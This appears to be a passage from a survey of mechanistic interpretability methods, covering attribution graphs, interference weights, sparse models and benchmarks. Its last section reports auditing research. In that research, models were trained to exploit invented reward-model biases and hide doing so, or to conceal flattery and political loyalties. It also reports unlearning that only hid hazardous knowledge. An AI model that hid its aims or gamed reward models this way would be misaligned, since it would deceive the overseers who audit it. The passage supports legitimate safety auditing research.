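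The paper's own method gives each connection a separate score at every position. It also scores the links that attention makes between positions by swapping in a query, key or value from another prompt, recomputing the head's output, and using a gradient to estimate how much the prediction would change.

On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits had far fewer connections than ordinary ones and matched the model about as well. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its connections at every position, while the new kind can include a connection at just one.

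Separate scores for each token position are easy to average across prompts that all have the same structure. But in real datasets, the ninth token may be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span and then average across prompts.

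A language model can choose the spans, but it does better when told which tokens affect the studied model's prediction. Without this information, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When given the information, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as human researchers had done, and the circuits generally became more faithful. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3-8B, the automatic spans worked slightly better than the human ones, which researchers had designed for GPT-2 small. The best division may therefore depend on the model as well as the prompts.

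Every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. If the spans are "giver" and "recipient", a researcher would have to analyse sentences that begin "Mary and John" separately from those that begin "John and Mary". Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span.

### Choosing and varying an input set

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down which inputs the claim should cover before running the model. "Head 9.9 copies the recipient's name in sentences about gifts" needs a narrower set than "head 9.9 copies names".
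2. Draw inputs from at least two sources that differ in subject and style, and take a large enough sample. If a second behaviour occurs on 1% of inputs, 50 random inputs have only a 39% chance of including an example. About 300 are needed for a 95% chance.
3. Include weak and inactive cases as well as strong ones. For a neuron that seems to detect sentences beginning with a date, try dated sentences that don't activate it and sentences with the date in the middle.
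4. Label the token positions by their role, and look at the results for each prompt and position before averaging. If the prompts fall into two groups with different effects, analyse the groups separately.
5. For a circuit, repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples. Report the average overlap together with the circuit's size and error, because a tiny or inaccurate circuit can also be stable.
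6. Vary the names, wording, corrupted prompts and search settings one at a time. If several change together, it is hard to tell which one altered the result.
7. Set aside some prompts at the start, including some with different wording, and use them only after fixing the description and the settings. If the result doesn't hold on the reworded prompts, limit the claim to the kind of prompt on which it did.

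## Single-prompt explanations compared with global ones

Because of this dependence on inputs, some researchers summarise a model over as many inputs as possible, hoping that the quirks of individual prompts will average out. Others explain one prompt in detail and make no claims about other prompts.

### Summaries over a whole dataset

An input attribution scores each word of a text by how much it affected the output. Averaging these scores over a dataset gives a global ranking of words, but opposite effects can cancel. Suppose "not" adds 2 to a film review's positive score in "not bad" and subtracts 2 in "not good". If both phrases are equally common, the average is 0. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, which shows that the word matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score. Neither average shows that the effect depends on the next word.

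Concept tests ask about an idea instead of a word. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known one, TCAV, in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier supplies a direction $v$ for "striped". The score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra logit:

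$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } \nabla L\cdot v>0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the zebra logit at that layer. The score doesn't measure the size of each effect, so a concept scores 0.9 if it slightly raises the logit on 90 pictures and sharply lowers it on the other 10. The method also can't find a concept that nobody thought to test.

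Summit, a visual summary tool that Hohman and colleagues built in 2019, draws a graph of the neurons that respond most often to a class of images and the strongest connections between them. If some photographs of wolves have snow in the background and others have forest, the graph can include neurons for both, although no single photograph activates all of them.

AttentionViz (Yeh et al., 2023) does something similar for attention. It plots a head's query and key vectors from many sentences on one chart, arranged so that a query tends to lie near the keys it matches. Users can see whether a head matches words by meaning or by position. But a query may lie next to a key from a different sentence, which it could never attend to, and the chart doesn't show which other tokens in the same sentence were competing for attention.

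### Simplified models that stop matching

Another approach is to study a simpler substitute for the network. The substitute may be a separate model, such as a decision tree trained to copy the network's predictions, or the same network with its vectors reduced to a few dimensions or clusters.

A simplified substitute may match the network only on familiar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, and held back test examples that differed systematically from the training data. They then simplified the models with dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on the held-back examples. In some cases the simplified version failed on new examples that the original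 handled, and in others it did better than the original, which is just as misleading because people relying on the simplified version would expect the original to succeed on examples where it fails.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of a network that had learned to report an easy property of its input and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. How much activations vary along a direction is a poor guide to whether the network needs it. A simplified version of a network should match the original on unfamiliar inputs before anyone draws conclusions from it.

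### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains why a model produced a specific token on a specific prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It uses a substitute for the model and corrects that substitute separately for each prompt.

The substitute, called a replacement model, swaps the MLP neurons for features from a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a dictionary trained to reproduce the output of every MLP block using few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

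Run on its own, the replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the real computation.

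Freezing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. The graph can then give each connection a simple value:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ sums over all paths from source to target that pass through no other feature. If the source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the source adds 2 to the target's input. Suppose the target's total input is 3 and the target is active only when its input is above 2. Without this source, its input would be 1, so it would be inactive.

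To make a graph, a user follows these steps:

1. Enter a prompt, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and choose the output token to explain, here "Austin". Choosing another token gives a different graph.
2. Let the tool run the model and work backwards from that token's logit. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output and the corrections, which appear as "error nodes" with no explanation of their own.
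3. Prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.
4. Read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group those that play the same part.
5. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Pruning needs a measure of each node's total influence on the output, including its influence through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues make the connections positive and scale them so that those entering each node sum to one. They then add up the paths of every length:

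$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

In this formula, $A$ is the matrix of scaled connections. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to a Texas feature, and that feature supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", the path contributes 0.2.

The table shows the results of pruning one graph, for a prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for. Error nodes and deleted nodes lower it.

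| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that fits on one screen has therefore already lost a good deal.

### How often the graphs help

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

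Their tests on the original model supported this reading. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which would be unexpected if it were relying on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they describe these cases as existence proofs. The cases show that Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps, but not how often.

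Even a clear graph is more reliable across a few layers than across many. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

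Some of the difference comes from the dictionary. On an analogy about Copenhagen, a dictionary with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer dictionary merged them into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal gradually, the graph doesn't show that.

When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. Missing features are harder to notice than error nodes, because the graph shows only active features. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. If it wrongly recognises a name and invents an answer, the suppressed features are an important part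 of the explanation but don't appear in the graph. Comparing a prompt about a famous person with one about an invented person can reveal them.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making these graphs on open models. Users can also set features to chosen values and observe the output. The library needs a trained transcoder, which is expensive to produce. Arora and colleagues avoid this expense by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on their measures, so the choice may depend on the model and the scoring method.

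### Explaining where the model looked

The original graphs freeze attention, so they show what a head carried but not why it attended there. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains almost nothing. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, without showing how the model identified B as the correct answer.

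Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as HeadVis later did. They also calculated how much of each connection in the graph passes through each head $h$:

$$\text{loading}_h=a_s a_t\,\big(v_s W_V^h W_O^h\cdot v_t\big)\,A^h_{ts}$$

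Here $a$ is a feature's activation, $v$ is its direction, $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. A user can select a connection, find the heads with the largest loadings, and look up which feature pairs made those heads attend.

A signal can pass through several heads in succession, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using a separate dictionary for the residual stream at each layer, so that every connection spans one layer. A connection can still involve several heads in that layer, but not a chain of heads across layers. However, the steps through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, which may make the graph even more specific to its prompt.

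For "Aunt Sally", the important heads matched both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model gave common aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the other heads was frozen, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

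In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing it on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. The graph still didn't explain how the model worked out which option was correct, because error nodes obscured the earlier steps.

The extension also revealed, unexpectedly, that when Haiku was asked about a banana's colour, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour in the question was right and others if it was wrong. Haiku did not seem to recall the colour and then compare it with the one in the question. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

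Like HeadVis, the method can miss competition between tokens, so users still have to look for it by hand. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an open version from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. This version represents attention with its own trained features and works on Qwen3-1.7B.

### Why not read the weights?

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so they seem the natural place to look for a global explanation. If one feature writes to the residual stream along $d_s$ and a later feature reads along $e_t$, the virtual weight between them is

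$$V_{st}=d_s\cdot e_t.$$

On any prompt, the direct effect of one feature on another is the virtual weight between them multiplied by the first feature's activation. A table of virtual weights would therefore work like a wiring diagram.

There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Three directions in a plane, for example, can be at most 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5. A feature that reads along one of them also picks up the other two, whether or not this is useful. With millions of features sharing a few thousand dimensions, almost every pair has some connection. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects an output.

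These accidental connections are called interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. Inactive features contribute nothing on a single prompt, so most of them drop out of the explanation, along with their accidental connections.

Their toy model represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were large and positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated them.

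Ameisen and colleagues tried weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

For a feature that leads the 18-layer model to name a game, many of the largest raw weights were for connections to unrelated ideas, but the adjusted list made much more sense. The adjustment can also promote a tiny weight just because its features often occur together. And if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero even if it is important.

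### A one-layer model with 331 million connections

None of this had identified particular interference weights in a trained language model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did so in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, four attention heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They trained it on English text and code, and left out normalisation steps so that every path is a fixed product of matrices.

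They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. Tokens and positions together make 5,120 inputs.

| Connection | Calculation | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
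| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model's predictions exactly.

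Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in the title of an academic paper. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

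The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who read the weights in order of size would start with a useless connection.

To find such weights, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads to a logit, they estimate it as

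$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability of the target token. For a direct weight from "IN", $s$ is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the weight to "utions" is 2, but other paths hold that token's probability at 0.00001. The weight's effectiveness at an "IN" token is then about 0.00002. If the weight to "E" is 1 and the probability of "E" is 0.2, its effectiveness is 0.08, so the smaller weight is 4,000 times more effective. These numbers are invented, but the real gap was similar, with the weight to "utions" about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

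Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-p(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\big].$$

The last term counts only when the target token is the correct next token. For "utions" after "IN", that never happens, which leaves only the logarithm. The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so the weight can only be harmful. With the invented numbers for "E", removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 when "E" is correct and lowers it by 0.14 when it isn't. If "E" is correct a fifth of the time, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.06 on average, so the weight is helpful overall. Most weights have mixed effects like this, and it can take a lot of text to find out whether the average is positive or negative.

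When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top of the list. "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

### How far the sorting helps

Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changed the list. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights were on Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

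A feature that responds to line breaks in code was harder to understand. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, which wrongly suggested that it tracks position in the text. Position reaches the feature by two routes that almost cancel out. The most effective weights were negative ones from spaces and other blank tokens. Attention brings in a signal that the surrounding text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to blanks that are not line breaks.

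In a sample of 1,111 weights across the whole model, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times more effective than any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from all six groups, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

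| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.0702 |

A rise of 0.0107 nats makes perplexity about 1% worse, and a rise of 0.0702 makes it about 7% worse. Removing most of the connections therefore hurts performance only slightly, but even the smallest version in the table has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the connections left, which is roughly the size of the original model.

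A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half had positive average helpfulness, but an estimated 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% supply 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage.

The model was also still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights. In Olah and colleagues' toy models, however, interference remained after full training. Turner and colleagues conclude that the next step is to find better units than tokens and transcoder features, since the same computation can need many connections in one set of units and few in another. Their measurements would take too much compute on a large model.

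### Training a model to have fewer connections

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" searches for the smallest circuit that can do each of 20 simple tasks, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. The circuits in its sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An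 attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine. A person could check all 41 without choosing any prompts, which would be infeasible in an ordinary transformer.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure in the full model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did start closing long nested lists incorrectly. A successful prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence than a low loss on the prompts used to find the circuit.

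Drori replicated the work and reported in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the search can produce circuits that were not really present in the original model. The search favors small circuits that do the task, but it does not require their parts to behave as they do in the full model. Gao and colleagues had also deleted the circuits from the full models, which badly damaged performance. The full models therefore need those parts, but may use them differently than the isolated circuits do.

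Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models. In preliminary work, they tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' activations.

### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weight matrices into simpler parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), each part reads from one direction and writes to another:

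$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. For each token, a second network estimates how important each part is, from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few parts matter on any given token.

The key requirement is that the model's output stays almost the same when the researchers switch off any combination of the unimportant parts, fully or partly. This rules out a false solution in which the method splits one mechanism into a hundred copies and uses a different copy for each kind of text. That solution fails because the output becomes too large if some of the supposedly unused copies stay on. The researchers test both random combinations and combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

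In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the decomposition used about 10,000 of 38,912 available parts, with an average of 205 on each token. Making four times as many parts available did not increase the number in use. Transcoders, by contrast, tend to divide broad features into narrower ones as they grow. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

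The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With every part switched on, the decomposition had a loss of 2.72, so splitting the model added little error. When the researchers kept only the parts with an importance above 0.5, the loss was 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training. The damaging combinations were worse. A 20-step search for them changed the output distribution moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 160-step search raised the divergence to 25. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such search, but given these results, some parts could well matter more than their importance suggests.

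Most parts in the query and key matrices had weights in several attention heads, so examining one head may reveal only a fraction of what a part does.

### From one sum to ten thousand

Some domains are larger than a single prompt but, unlike all text, small enough to cover completely. Ameisen and colleagues began with a graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku. One path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit this account.

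The researchers then ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked at the virtual weights between features active on at least ten of them. Restricting the domain to addition removed most of the interference. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both led to features for an answer ending in 5, so the pattern in the first graph was part of a more general one. Even here, the researchers had mislabelled several features when they judged them only by examples of ordinary text.

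A similar order of work suits less tidy subjects. Researchers can use a single-prompt graph to choose which features or heads to examine, then test them on many prompts with localised queries before making a global claim.

| | Localised query | Single-prompt graph | Global account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What does this site contain or do on these inputs? | Which steps led to this token on this prompt? | What does this component or connection do on any input? |
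| Coverage | A few sites and a chosen input set | Much of the network, on one prompt | Ideally all inputs, but in practice one dataset, domain or small model |
| Cost | One run per prompt to read a site, and thousands for a full patching sweep | An expensive dictionary, trained once, then many backward passes and careful reading for each graph | Statistics over millions of tokens, and possibly millions of weights to interpret |
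| Typical error | Missing a backup component, or treating a role on these prompts as general | Mistaking the replacement model's steps for the original's | Hiding exceptions in an average, or treating interference as a real connection |
| Best check | Change the site and repeat the test on new kinds of prompt | Change the features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph | Predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, then test it |

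## Tests against known mechanisms and use in safety audits

Correct predictions about new inputs are good evidence for an explanation, but an explanation that gets the mechanism wrong can also predict correctly. Researchers can check an explanation directly against the mechanism only if they already know the mechanism, and for ordinary language models they don't. Some have therefore built networks whose mechanism they chose in advance.

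### Networks built around a known circuit

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The user writes the program in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention and MLP blocks can do. This one computes, at each token, what fraction of the text so far is the letter x:

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
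prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The `select` line describes an attention pattern in which each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and `aggregate` averages `is_x` over those tokens, giving 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Tracr builds an MLP block that computes `is_x` and an attention head in the next layer that does the averaging, so any method that credits the averaging to a different component is wrong.

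Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and sets most of the weights to zero. A method could do well on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a collection of networks trained by gradient descent to implement specified circuits. The researchers assign each variable in a program to a component of the network. During training, they replace that component's activation with its activation on another input, and penalise the network if its output differs from what the program would return with the corresponding variable swapped. They also replace the activations of components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, the network could also compute a variable outside the circuit, and the specified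 circuit would be incomplete.

The weights of these networks look more like those of ordinary models, and one of them performs a version of the Mary-and-John task. But the second penalty also discourages backup heads, which are one of the main reasons patching misleads people in GPT-2 small.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, to compare methods on the same tasks. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a model from InterpBench.

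The first track asks each method to find a circuit. Since a method can look good at one circuit size and bad at another, MIB measures faithfulness $f$ at many sizes and combines the results into two scores:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's connections. A high CPR means the method finds the components that help with the task. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the full model, which requires also keeping components that hurt performance on the task, such as head 10.7. If faithfulness is 0.6 for the smaller half of the circuit sizes and 1.2 for the larger half, CPR is 0.9 and CMD is 0.3. Compared with a faithfulness of 1 for the larger half, overshooting to 1.2 improves CPR but worsens CMD.

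MIB can check whether a method picked the right connections only on the InterpBench model, whose correct circuit is known. On the other four models, it can only compare the circuit's outputs with the model's. The best methods on this track were attribution patching, especially with integrated gradients, and methods that train a mask to select connections.

The second track starts from a variable that the researcher names, such as the position of the repeated name. The method has to find the part of a layer's activation that encodes this variable. It is scored on how often swapping that part between two runs changes the answer as changing the variable would. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activation's raw coordinates. DAS had an advantage because its training optimises nearly the same quantity the track measures,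 though on different examples. It could also have scored highly by working through a hidden pathway.

Teams in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 improved results on both tracks, partly by combining several circuit-finding methods and using nonlinear methods to locate variables.

MIB's results are a reasonable guide to which method to try first on a short prompt with a short answer, but a much weaker one for a deployed model that works through a long task with tools. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and a deployed agent may write thousands of tokens before the action that researchers want to explain. They would first have to decide which token to ask about, which the benchmark's tasks mostly don't require.

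### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common statistical analysis found active spots in its brain because it tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has many similar cases, in which a method finds a plausible explanation of an untrained network with random weights.

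Most of the methods in use have produced seemingly meaningful results on networks with random weights. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of image classifiers and found that some popular heatmaps of important pixels hardly changed. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the features scored about as high on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear directions of DAS with flexible nonlinear maps and got perfect scores on the Mary-and-John task from language models with random weights.

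A random network still represents different inputs differently. Each word has its own vector, and the layers scramble these vectors without erasing the information in them, so a probe or dictionary can recover a lot about the text. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the map was powerful enough to solve the task on its own.

The most direct control is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network and report both results. If a probe for repeated names scores 97% on the trained model and 90% on the untrained one, training accounts for at most 7 points. This control would catch all three failures above. It is less useful for patching a whole head, because an untrained model has no real tendency to predict "Mary" that a patch could restore.

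Searching many sites requires a different control, one for false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 2,160 pairs of head and position mattered on the Mary-and-John prompt, testing each pair at a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 108. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00002. A researcher can also choose sites using one set of prompts and test them on another.

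Some controls take less work, such as random directions, as in the test of BERT neurons, and random labels, as in the control tasks for probes. If a method passes all of these controls, what it finds depends on training, but the model may still not use it.

### Audits with a planted motive

Auditors look for unwanted behaviour or hidden aims in a model. To test which tools help, researchers can train a hidden aim into a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

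Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained in two stages. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Finding a habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, did not count as success.

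Some of the agents had natural language autoencoders, which produce a text description of a chosen activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these agents won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the autoencoders won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations across the answer, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

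Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the habits. The researchers had trained both tools on generic text that didn't include the invented documents.

However, the verbaliser that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the autoencoder's training brought this knowledge out. That is fine for an audit, which aims to find out what the model has learned. But the descriptions are weaker evidence that the particular activation contained the information, because the verbaliser could have detected a hint of chocolate in the activation and filled in the rest from its own weights.

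The best tool depended on which data agents could search. When agents could search only the early training documents, a query such as "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoders added nothing. Agents with all of the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the autoencoders helped them. The autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of separate habits that agents found.

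AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, has many more targets, with 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. These include flattery and secret political loyalties, which the models don't reveal when asked. Some tools that work on the model's internals helped the investigating agent, but it did best with tools that only questioned the model, particularly those that used another model to write varied prompts. Several tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, perhaps because it had to decide when to use them and which outputs to believe.

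The two results can both be right. Many of AuditBench's behaviours show up in the model's answers once someone asks the right question. In the Haiku game, the answers also showed the habits, but not the motive behind them. Internal tools are more useful when an auditor wants to know why a model does something.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. This requires a copy of the original model, which the company that trained it would normally have. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

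### What auditors found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, a model in which nobody had planted anything, before releasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to suggest explanations for the model's odd behaviour, then looked for other evidence.

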